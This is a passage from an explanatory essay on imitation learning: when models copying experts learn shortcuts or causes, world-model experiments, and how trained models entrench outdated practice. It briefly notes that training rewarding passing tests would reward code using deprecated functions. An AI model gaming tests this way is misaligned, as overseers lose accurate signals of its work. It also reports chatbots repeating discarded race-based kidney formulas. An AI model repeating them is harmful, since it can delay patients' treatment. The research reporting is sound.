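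With one version of it, the copy trained to control the hopping robot had about ten times the error of ordinary cloning when predicting the expert on recordings held back from training. Yet that copy scored more than twice as high when it controlled the robot. A developer who chose the copy that better matched the expert would have chosen the one that performed worse.

### Asking experts to point

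An expert can also tell the model what to look at. In *CIVIL* (2025), Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues describe a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands beside the cup. The demonstrations don't show whether the robot should reach for the cup or for the spot next to the bowl. So the teacher attaches markers to the objects that matter and says things like "pick up the cup", and the robot learns to ignore the rest of the scene. It doesn't need the markers after training.

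In simulations and on a real robot arm, this worked better than methods that left the robot to find the relevant features by itself, especially in new situations. The advantage held when all the teachers had the same amount of time, including the time spent placing markers. But the teacher has to know which features matter. That is easy with a coffee cup, but the shoppers who chose among identical stockings would have marked the fabric, even though it was the same in every pair.

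Tracking experts' eyes might capture cues they can't name. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, GazeGNN, which combines X-rays with records of where radiologists looked. But gaze is ambiguous, because a radiologist might look at a chest drain only to check that it is in the right place.

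Batchuluun and colleagues' own method penalizes a model during training when it attends more to the area outside the lungs than to the lungs. It also discourages the model from relying too heavily on any one of shape, texture or brightness. Together, these changes raised F1, a standard accuracy score where 1 is perfect, from 0.899 to 0.931. But the training and test images came from the same collection, which combined X-rays from many hospitals, so a model could still have used differences between the sources, including differences in contrast inside the lungs.

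There is better evidence that developers can weaken a shortcut they already know about. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), AI coding agents built a pneumothorax detector to meet clinicians' requirements. At first, 40 percent of its false alarms were on images with chest drains, compared with the 16 percent expected if drains played no role. The agents reduced this to 19 percent. The finished model still caught only about 60 percent of pneumothoraces at its default setting, so weakening a shortcut doesn't guarantee that a model will learn enough valid reasons for its labels.

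### When nobody recorded the reason

All these remedies depend on the real reason being somewhere in the data, and sometimes it isn't. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas* points out that doctors often feel a melanoma to estimate how thick it is. A model trained on photographs has no record of what they felt.

Suppose that among lesions that look identical in photographs, a surgeon makes a wide cut around the 30 percent that feel firm. A model trained on the photographs and the surgeon's choices will learn that the chance of a wide cut is 30 percent. More photographs would make that estimate more precise but reveal nothing about firmness. A surgeon who made wide cuts at random 30 percent of the time would leave the same records. Telling these surgeons apart is harder than telling apart two formulas that happen to agree on the training cases, because no test on photographs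 could do it.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, study how much a copy can recover in such cases. One of their examples is an airline that sets ticket prices. Its managers know about seasonal patterns and coming events that the dataset leaves out. Operating costs also change the final price, but the managers don't know those costs when they choose the profit margin. In their model:

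recorded action = expert's rule(recorded situation, what only the expert knew) + noise

The history can contain clues to what the expert knew. If prices to one city have risen all week, the managers may have heard about a festival there. The best a copy can do is infer from the history what the managers might have known and average the actions they would have taken.

The noise causes a different problem. If fuel has been expensive for two weeks, the added expense raises today's price and also affected last week's prices and sales. A copy might wrongly learn that the managers raise prices in response to those sales. Shao and colleagues avoid this by using records from before the current noise began, which help predict today's situation but are unrelated to today's noise. The copy is then fitted so that its errors average out to zero whatever those older records contain.

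Their method outperformed earlier ones in simulated tasks. It assumes that the noise is added to the expert's action and that its influence ends after a known time. Without such assumptions, the records are generally not enough to recover the expert's rule. Even with them, the copy learns the best available guess at the expert's action but does not recover the hidden information.

### What if the unexpected feature is real?

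A model that relies on something experts ignore may have found something they missed. Nurses in neonatal intensive care used signs of infection that had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a model might detect such signs before any nurse does. Even a known shortcut can be informative. Alex DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a model might rate a patient as more likely to have COVID-19 because they look elderly on the X-ray. He called this shortcut "not wrong per se", but objected that doctors would expect the result to reflect signs of disease. A doctor who had already considered the patient's age would count it twice.

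Automated checks can't easily settle such cases. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses an AI model to inspect the features that a network has learned from X-rays. The AI model's instructions define a cue as spurious if it predicts the label but isn't itself evidence of pneumothorax, so a model following them could reject a true sign of the disease that nobody has recognized yet.

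Before judging whether a feature is real, researchers should check that the model uses it. Sourget and colleagues could recover patients' age and sex from their models' internal numbers, but they warn that this doesn't show the models relied on either. A better test is to change the feature and leave the rest of the image alone, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers.

Researchers can then check whether the feature predicts the disease itself, and not just the expert's label, among patients from the same hospital. They should repeat this at hospitals with different equipment and habits. A chest drain would pass both checks, because doctors everywhere use drains to treat pneumothorax. But a drain appears only after a diagnosis, so it is useless to a model meant to make that diagnosis. The feature must therefore also predict the disease on X-rays taken before treatment.

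A fish plant could run a similar test if its app relied on a faint pattern at the edge of the tail that no grader had mentioned. It could photograph fish from several boats under the same light, before graders handled them. Then it could choose pairs that the graders rated the same, where only one fish had the pattern, and ask people to taste both without knowing which was which. If the fish with the pattern reliably tasted better, the graders could learn something from the app.

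## Does predicting experts at scale force a model to learn causes?

If an app grades tuna by the table in the photograph, a fish plant could probably fix it by training it on photographs from many other plants. Once the table no longer predicts the grade, the model can only improve by using the fish. Some researchers think that, in the same way, a model that has to predict enough of people's words and decisions will eventually have to learn their causes, because nothing else predicts as well.

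If predicting experts at scale forces a model to learn causes, medical imaging models learned shortcuts because their datasets were small and badly assembled, and a model trained to imitate an expert on enough data would acquire the knowledge behind the expert's decisions.

### The argument from prediction

In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)* (2023), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a model trained to predict the next word might match people but never surpass them. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that to predict a word well, you have to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He reasoned that people's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write, so a model that predicts their writing well enough must have learned something about those too. He thought such a model could extrapolate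 to how a person wiser than anyone in its training data would behave.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, added that predicting a person can take more ability than being that person. Suppose someone posts a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The writer picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and types 8,633, 89, 97. A model reading from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. With much larger primes, multiplying is still easy but factoring becomes extremely hard. Similarly, a scientist writing up an experiment already has the results, while the model has to predict them from the description of the method. Yudkowsky also compares the model to an actress who can work out which mistakes her character would make without being as error-prone herself.

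These examples show that training on human text keeps rewarding a model for getting better after it has reached human ability, but not that the model will get better. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models obviously won't factor large numbers this way. In the comments on the post, one defender conceded that knowing the lowest possible error doesn't help much in predicting the error a particular system could reach.

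The causes of an expert's decisions also aren't quite the same as the expert's knowledge. A full explanation of why a wholesaler gave a tuna its grade would include the fat in the flesh, but also the wholesaler's eyesight and mood. A model would need some version of what the wholesaler knows to predict the wholesaler's grades for any fish under any conditions, but it may not need this to predict grades for ordinary yellowfin.

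### What low error leaves open

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use the history of astronomy to show that it's possible to predict something accurately without understanding it. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. He could then predict the planets' positions almost perfectly, but he couldn't explain why they moved this way or apply the pattern to other problems. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also covered falling objects and tides. An ellipse fitted to a spacecraft's orbit would stop predicting its path once the craft fired its engine.

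Kepler's ellipses are slightly wrong because the planets also pull on each other, so a model trained on enough precise observations would have to go beyond ellipses to reduce its error further. This is a good reason to expect more data to help, but it applies only if the simpler pattern fails in the training data often enough to affect the average error.

Even a perfect predictor might not have learned the causes. Suppose a model learns from hospital records exactly how often patients have an infection, a fever, both or neither. It can then predict infections from fevers as well as those records allow. But the frequencies could be the same whether infections cause fevers or fevers cause infections. The difference matters when nurses start giving every patient a drug that lowers fever. If infections cause fevers, the drug doesn't affect the infections, so a normal temperature is no longer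 a sign that a patient is uninfected. More records from before the drug was introduced wouldn't show which causes which. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that this ambiguity is a general obstacle to adapting to new conditions.

A language model has an advantage here over a model trained only on one doctor's diagnoses, because the language model's training text includes reports of what happened when doctors gave such drugs and plain statements that infections cause fevers.

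### What an agent must learn to cope with change

Richens and Everitt asked what an agent, meaning any person or system that makes decisions, must have learned if it can already cope with change. In their setup, the agent receives some information and makes a decision, and its score depends on that decision and on the state of the world. The world consists of variables linked by cause and effect. A shift is an outside change to some of those variables, such as curing a disease. Regret is how far the agent's average score after the shift falls below the best possible average.

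They proved that in almost all such problems, an agent with no regret under a very large set of shifts must have learned the true causal model, including which variables affect which and by how much. An agent with small regret must have learned an approximate version, which may leave out weak causes and has an error at most proportional to the regret.

The proof reconstructs the causal model from the agent's decisions alone, without requiring the agent to state probabilities or name causes. Suppose a doctor treats a group of patients whenever more than half of them probably have a disease. We tell the doctor that a random share of the group has already been cured, and raise that share until the doctor stops treating. If this happens at 37.5 percent, and the doctor always decides correctly, then 80 percent of the group must have had the disease originally, because 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5.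 We can learn how other variables affect the disease by asking similar questions about changes to them.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor knows they have had it but can't relearn the job by making random decisions and seeing who recovers. To decide well from the first day, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that could do the same would need a similar causal model.

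The proof covers decisions that don't change the situation being judged, such as a diagnosis, though Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to decisions that do. They also expect that an agent that can handle fewer kinds of change would need only part of the causal model.

### What an agent must learn to plan ahead

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result about agents that act over many steps. In this case the world stays the same and the goals vary. A world model here means the probability of each possible result of each action in each situation. One of their examples is a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine, which takes several steps, or go and find an engineer. A competent robot picks the option more likely to work, so its choice carries information about both. By asking an agent to choose between many carefully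 designed pairs of goals, we can work out its world model to within this error:

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true probability of a result, n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and about 0.03 for goals of 501 steps.

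Real agents are less consistent than this, so Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a simulated world with 20 situations and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered fairly accurate world models, which became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

But an agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a world model. Richens and colleagues proved that its choices can be perfect and still reveal nothing about the probabilities of success. It picks the action with the best chance, which is the same action whether the chances are 90 and 80 percent or 20 and 10 percent. When a plan takes several steps, the best choice depends on the actual probabilities. Three steps that each work 90 percent of the time are better than a single step that works 70 percent of the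 time, because all three succeed about 73 percent of the time, but at 85 percent each they are worse, because that falls to about 61 percent.

Behavioral cloning also has a one-step objective, because it scores a model on the expert's next action. The copy may still learn something about how the world works. If the expert plans ahead, the plan affects the next action, and a copy that acted as well as the expert for every goal in every situation would have to contain a world model too. But both theorems show what an agent must have learned if it does well across a huge range of conditions or goals, and a low error on recorded decisions doesn't establish that a copy is this capable.

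The theorems are more useful as a warning that if an expert's records aren't enough to determine what causes what, no copy trained on them alone can be relied on to handle every change in conditions. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent could achieve every goal under current conditions without knowing enough to cope when those conditions change.

### The board inside an Othello model

Researchers can check whether a model has learned how something works if they already know how it works, as they do with board games. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. A list of past moves doesn't include the discs' current colors, so someone with only the list must replay the game to know which moves are legal.

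In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the next move from such lists. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, but it learned to make legal moves almost every time. It might have done this by picking up superficial patterns in the lists, or by keeping track of the board.

To find out, they trained probes, which are small separate models that try to read the state of each square from the language model's internal numbers. The probes worked, but a model can contain information without using it. So the researchers ran a second test:

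1. Record the board that the probe reads and the moves that the model predicts.
2. Change the model's internal numbers until the probe reads a board that differs in one square.
3. Check whether the model now predicts the moves that would be legal on the changed board.

It did, so its predictions depended on the internal board. According to Richens and Everitt, this worked even for boards unlike any in the training data. Later researchers found that the model stores the board in a simple form. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a probe that only computes weighted sums can read the board if the probe labels the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports similar results from a four-layer model, half the depth of the original. Even a model with one layer made legal moves about 95 percent of the time.

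The training data help explain why the model learned the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes them as sequences of random legal moves. The model had no style of play to imitate, and memorizing games would not have helped it much because most games soon reach positions that never came up in training. It could only learn which moves were legal, and that depends on the board. Because the moves were random, the experiment doesn't show whether a model that copies strong players learns why their moves are good.

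Vafa and colleagues found that the internal board may also be incomplete. They trained models on Othello, then trained them further to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. The reconstructions often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. In another test, they gave each board a random label, retrained a model on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. A transformer, the design behind most language models, scored 0.70 out of 1 after training on Othello, compared with 0.71 for an untrained one.

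These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. Li's team tested whether the model used its internal board to choose legal moves, and a partly wrong board can be good enough for choosing them. A model that imitates an expert might likewise learn only as much about the expert's world as it needs to predict the recorded decisions.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar experiment with planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict where each planet would be next. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on planets in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 percent of the points. If the model had already been using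 forces to predict positions, this should have been easy, but its force predictions were poor.

They also trained the model to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program that searches for a formula to describe the model's answers. The true law is:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

F is the force, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. For one group of solar systems, the program found this formula instead:

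F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

The formula doesn't include the distance or the sun's mass. The program found a different formula for each of the five groups the researchers tried. When they repeated the test on a model given the masses, positions and velocities directly, the program found the correct law every time. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the original model had learned a patchwork of rules of thumb for predicting orbits.

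In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and attributed its result to the extra training. Without retraining the model, they used a linear probe to read the force from its internal numbers. On 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data, the probe's answers had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. A linear probe that used only the raw positions had a correlation of 0.45, so the model had carried out much of the force calculation itself. After retraining like that of Vafa and colleagues, the model's own answers had a correlation of 0.05. Every sun in the retraining data had the same mass, and the retrained model had lost information about the planets' speed and distance from the sun.

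Retraining can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues probed models that were bad at predicting supernova explosions and found almost no trace of the explosion's energy. One model seemed to predict the energy fairly well after retraining, presumably because it learned to do so during retraining.

This is a serious objection to the claim that the orbit model had learned nothing like gravity. But being able to read the force from the model doesn't show that the model uses it to predict orbits, which is why Li's team edited the Othello board as well as reading it. The original result also matters in practice, because companies often adapt a model to a new job by retraining it on a small, narrow dataset, and knowledge that disappears during retraining won't help them much.

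Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the problem in the original training. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, like a word. The model therefore had to learn which intervals were adjacent, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave their models the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the past positions during training so that the models learned to handle their own small errors.

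This improved the predictions, but what the models learned still depended on how many past positions they could use. The table shows how accurately linear probes could read the force and the shape of the ellipse, where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the model seems to have fitted an ellipse and followed it, as Kepler did. With two, it had too little history to fit a curve well, but it could work out the planet's position and velocity, which Newton's method needs. Liu and colleagues made that method easier to apply by giving every sun the same gravitational pull. If the pull had varied between suns, the model could not have worked out its strength from two positions.

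The model that fitted ellipses also predicted the planets' paths more accurately, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. This challenges Sutskever's argument, since the better predictor represented the force less accurately. Liu and colleagues speculate that the model using forces would do better in situations unlike its training data. If the training data had included planets that a passing star pulled off course, fitting ellipses would have worked less well in training too.

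### When does prediction favor causes?

A model is more likely to learn causes if its data vary in ways that break the simpler patterns. The ten million solar systems offered little such variation, because the planets in all of them followed ellipses. To teach a model how fires spread, a fire department would do better to add records of fires in unfamiliar buildings than of more ordinary house fires, especially if the records included what happened after each order, which many decision logs leave out. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that text describes both people's actions and their consequences, so a language model can learn about both by predicting the next word.

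A model is also more likely to learn causes if it can't rely on memory. The Othello model faced too many possible games to memorize, and the orbit model computed forces when it was given only two past positions. But limiting a model this way can make its predictions worse, as it did for the orbit model.

What a model learns also depends on the task, because training doesn't correct a shortcut that always works. Choosing legal Othello moves requires knowing most of the board, and reaching a distant goal requires knowing how likely each step is to succeed. Reinforcement learning on many different tasks can favor such knowledge over shortcuts even where imitation doesn't. Richens and Everitt argue that rewarding agents across many environments favors learning causal models, though agents may still fail to learn them if the causes can't be identified from the training data.

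Large language models meet these conditions better than most copies do. Their training text covers a very wide range of situations and includes the results of experiments. Some evidence suggests that they learn about the world the text describes. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who could read the locations of cities and the dates of historical events from the internal numbers of Meta's Llama-2.

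Even so, when Sutskever spoke to Patel again in November 2025, he was less impressed by how widely models could apply what they had learned. He said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people" and compared them to a student who becomes a champion at programming contests after 10,000 hours of practice, while another does very well after 100. He and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they also learn from rewards, so we can't tell from their abilities how much they would have learned from prediction alone.

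A model trained from scratch on one expert's decisions is much less likely to have learned causes. Its data are narrow, and it can often predict the next decision from the expert's habits and circumstances. A fish plant could make its grading app more likely to learn causes by adding photographs from other seasons, boats and cameras, and by training it to predict each fish's taste as well as the wholesaler's grade.

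## Does training on past practice stop it from being revised?

Even a model that learned why an expert made each decision would learn only the reasons the expert had at the time. If experts later change their minds, the old decisions stay in the training data as examples of correct practice.

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 similar patients. Doctors gave the first 900 an old treatment and the last 100 a better one. If the records don't distinguish early patients from later ones, a model trained by behavioral cloning minimizes its error by giving the old treatment a probability of 0.9, with an average error of about 0.33 per patient. A model that gave the better treatment a probability of 0.9 would have an average error of about 2.08, so training would push it back toward the old treatment.

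If the hospital treats 100 such patients a year and every doctor has switched, it will take more than eight years for the better treatment to outnumber the old one in the records. Until then, a model that always picks the most probable action will recommend the old treatment to everyone.

Adding dates to the records would help, because the model could then learn that doctors had switched. Language models have a further advantage because their training text includes announcements that a practice has changed and explanations of why. But it also includes what people wrote before the change, and there is often much more of that.

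### Why old answers go wrong

A practice can go out of date because the world changes, because the evidence changes or because people want something different from it.

Suppose fishing boats start freezing tuna in a way that darkens the flesh. An app trained on older photographs may grade good fish too low, even though the grades it learned from were right for the fish in those photographs. A plant using the app can keep the old grades if it records how each fish was frozen.

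Now suppose a blind tasting shows that a color the graders prized doesn't affect the flavor. The grades that relied on that color were wrong all along, and the plant has to correct or discard them.

Or customers might start to prefer leaner fish. The old grades matched what customers used to want, and studying the fish wouldn't reveal a problem with the grades. Somebody has to notice the new preference and set a new standard.

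### Formulas that medicine dropped

Doctors use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A 2009 equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. This raised an estimate of 55, below the usual cutoff of 60 for chronic kidney disease, to 64, so the adjustment could hide kidney damage and delay treatment. A 2021 version of the equation left race out.

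Two years later, in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked four chatbots nine questions, five times each, about such formulas and common racial misconceptions. All four sometimes gave race-based answers about kidneys or lungs. ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes included race in the kidney calculation when the question hadn't mentioned it, and some of their answers gave false claims about Black people's muscle mass as the reason.

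Yet all four models correctly denied that white people have larger brains than Black people. Omiye and colleagues suggest that feedback from human raters may have corrected the models on sensitive topics where misinformation is well known. Raters would have been less likely to catch an outdated formula that looked like routine medicine.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured how much race affected language models' estimates of kidney function. They made up 20,000 patients, asked three models from 2023 and 2024 for an estimate for each one, and fitted an equation of the standard form to the answers, much as Goldberg had fitted equations to psychologists' ratings. The multiplier for Black patients was 1.153 for GPT-4, almost the same as in the discarded equation. It was higher than that equation's for Claude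 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.227, and only 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three came out after the 2021 revision, so the date of a model's training data doesn't determine whether it follows current practice.

Newer models do better on a related test of bias in pain treatment. Doctors in the United States have long given Black patients less treatment for pain than white patients, and a model trained on their writing might do the same. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models the same cases, changing only the patient's stated race and sex, or a name that suggested them. None of the 1,386 comparisons across these models showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Earlier researchers had found such differences in GPT-2 and GPT-3.

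The result shows that a model doesn't have to reproduce every bias in its training text. The evidence is stronger for pain ratings than for opioid prescriptions, where a smaller study of four models couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The cases didn't involve the kidney and lung formulas, so the result is little evidence of whether newer models have dropped them.

### Superseded guidelines and outdated code

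Outdated answers are easier to identify in medicine because professional societies publish dated versions of their guidelines. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 721 multiple-choice questions about points where a guideline had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, the superseded one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 picked the current recommendation 70.7 percent of the time and the superseded one 15.1 percent. For Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, the figures were 53.6 and 27.1 percent.

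Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines got newer instead of dropping at the date a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that people have had less time to write about recent guidelines, so the training text contains less about them. If so, a model can miss a revision even when its training data include it, as the hospital's model did.

But the models knew current guidelines better than older ones. When a question asked what an older guideline had recommended, they were only about a quarter to a half as accurate. The researchers also asked, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether each recommendation was valid. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at about the right time in fewer than 4 percent of cases, so it had learned many current recommendations without learning when they took effect.

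A model can also agree with a new guideline without having learned about it. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) examined 20 cases in which GPT-4o followed guidelines published after its release, and reports that some of the recommendations had carried over from earlier versions, while others required only existing medical knowledge or ordinary empathy. A fair test of whether a model has updated therefore has to use the recommendations that changed.

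Programmers build on libraries of ready-made functions, and those libraries change. Maintainers sometimes deprecate a function, meaning they advise against using it and may later remove it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study of eight Python libraries in which 25 to 38 percent of the functions that models called were deprecated. On a 2025 test, leading models wrote working code for a specified library version only 48 to 51 percent of the time.

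Human programmers are slow to update their code too. According to an earlier study cited in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025), they eventually replace only 22 percent of the deprecated calls in it. The rest stay in the code, where a model can learn from them years after the maintainers advised against their use.

### How a copy can entrench a practice

So far the copy has only lagged behind its profession. Once people rely on it, it can also hold the profession back.

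In the hospital example, whether the old treatment survives depends on how often the doctors follow the model's advice. Every doctor had switched to the better treatment. Suppose the hospital now gives them a model that recommends the old one, and they follow its advice for 60 of every 100 patients. Every 100 patients then add 60 records of the old treatment and 40 of the better one, so the better treatment will never become the more common one in the records, however often the hospital retrains the model on them. If the doctors followed the advice for only 40 of every 100 patients, records of the better treatment would eventually outnumber those of the old one.

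*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that something similar can happen to beliefs. A language model learns what people believe and repeats it to them. They treat its answer as independent confirmation and become more confident. The next model learns from their greater confidence, and as the cycle repeats, everyone counts the same evidence many times.

They turned this into a mathematical model in which people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking honest but imprecise measurements and also consults an AI adviser, which combines everyone's current beliefs. The group locks in to a false value when:

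(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how much the adviser trusts each person's stated belief, and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the adviser. A trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and a trust of 0.1 means discounting it to a tenth. Below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth. Above it, the group keeps counting its early errors again faster than new measurements can correct them. With 100 people, the group crosses the threshold if λ₁ and λ₂ are both above 0.1, though Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

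The proof depends on people never realizing that the adviser's opinion is partly their own. It also leaves out other ways to correct an error, such as fact-checking or an AI that learns from sources besides people.

Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model to simulate 100 people consulting an AI authority about four contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority's opinions came from the group, and the group converged near one end of the range of opinion every time. But the simulated people received no new evidence, and the topics were matters of opinion, so the simulations don't show a group settling on something false despite evidence against it.

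Their real-world evidence comes from about 838,000 conversations between people and versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at each of three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When they followed the most active individual users, all six of their measures pointed toward less variety after updates, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

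They call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops happened. A narrower range of ideas in chats is also very different from a profession being unable to correct a mistake. The hypothesis describes a real danger for a workplace where people trust a copy and then train its replacement on their own decisions, but these data don't show that this has already happened.

### When AI overturns expert belief

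The strongest evidence against the worry comes from systems that have overturned what experts believed. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, without training on any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) compared it with a network of the same design trained to predict human moves. AlphaGo Zero was worse at predicting professionals' moves but played much better. It rediscovered many of the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners, then later preferred some that they hadn't known.

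AlphaGo Zero didn't learn by imitating past practice, so it had none to revise. Recent results in mathematics more directly challenge the idea that such training prevents revision, because language models start by imitating human text, including what mathematicians have written about which conjectures are probably true. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only barely faster than n. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, an internal OpenAI model refuted this by finding arrangements in which the number of pairs grows like n raised to a power just above 1. The power exceeded 1 by only about 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess was enough to refute the conjecture, and the mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the power to about 1.014.

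Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* describes ten more open problems that an OpenAI model solved, one of them by disproving a conjecture of Alain Connes. His *The Mathocalypse* covers an AI-generated method, published by OpenAI in October 2026, for multiplying two n-digit numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps. Experts had widely believed that n log n was the best possible. A model that could only repeat its teachers' beliefs would not have produced these results.

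In all these cases, though, a clear standard could show that the experts were wrong. Go has rules for deciding who won, and a mathematician or a computer can check a proof regardless of how many people believed the opposite. But a treatment's effect on survival may take ten years to appear, and by then the patients will have differed in many ways besides the treatment. Adoption takes time as well. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of change in society to be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by how fast AI's abilities improve. A profession could therefore have a model capable of finding a better practice and still take years to test and adopt it.

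An outdated practice can also produce good results on quick, checkable tests. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) tested ways of adapting models to the library versions a program has to use. When deprecated functions did not count as correct, the best method for updating old code succeeded 50.0 percent of the time. That method's success rate rose to 80.5 percent when they did count. Many of its programs ran properly but used functions that the maintainers had advised against. Training that rewarded passing tests would have rewarded those programs until the maintainers removed the functions.

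Better measurements may not settle a disagreement about aims, and medicine's race adjustments are partly such a case. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that kidney specialists dropped theirs quickly because its biological justification was especially weak. Elsewhere, some groups urged caution, since race can be a strong predictor and removing it might make disparities worse. In 2023 two professional societies endorsed lung equations that average across racial groups, a change that seems to have helped doctors recognize lung disease earlier in Black patients. A model trained only to predict people's lung measurements might have kept race as an input. Doctors also had to decide which measurements to treat as normal, and more accurate predictions wouldn't have settled that.

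### Can developers update an outdated copy?

A developer can retrain the copy, give it current documents when it answers, or correct particular mistakes directly.

Retraining works best when someone corrects the old data first. If the hospital only adds each year's new cases, the old treatment will dominate the training data for years. If it relabels the 900 old cases with the treatment doctors would choose now, the model can learn the change at once. But someone has to review those cases, and the better treatment may not suit every patient. Another approach is to train a model on the differences between old and new versions of a guideline, as *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) does for cancer treatment. The paper warns that outdated advice can be hard to spot when the model supports it with evidence that was valid under earlier standards.

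Retrieval, which gives a model current documents to consult, avoids retraining, but a model can find the right document and still answer incorrectly. Guan and colleagues tested GPT-5 on questions about current guidelines. It answered 79.7 percent correctly without search tools, 85.3 percent with one set of tools and 76.6 percent with another. In one failure, a model found the right guideline but also retrieved web pages that may have contradicted it. Similar problems occur in programming. *When LLMs Lag Behind* notes that a model may not follow correct documentation that conflicts with what it learned in training, and *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes a coding assistant that failed to find the right function even though it could search the internet.

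Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave models both the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, so they didn't have to search for it. They tested 1,709 changes. Another AI model graded the answers, and two doctors checked a sample. The table shows the percentage of answers that met each standard.

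| Model | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |

For example, an answer might adopt a new treatment but leave out which patients should get it. Such omissions aren't always harmful. In the doctors' sample of Qwen3-4B's answers, 61 of the 144 incomplete answers were clinically wrong. Telling this model to put the new evidence first reduced the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9 to 4.3 percent, but didn't clearly increase the share that included the whole change.

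Retrieval also depends on the new practice being written down. A hospital can look up a new guideline, but a fish plant whose graders have quietly changed their standard may have no document describing the new one.

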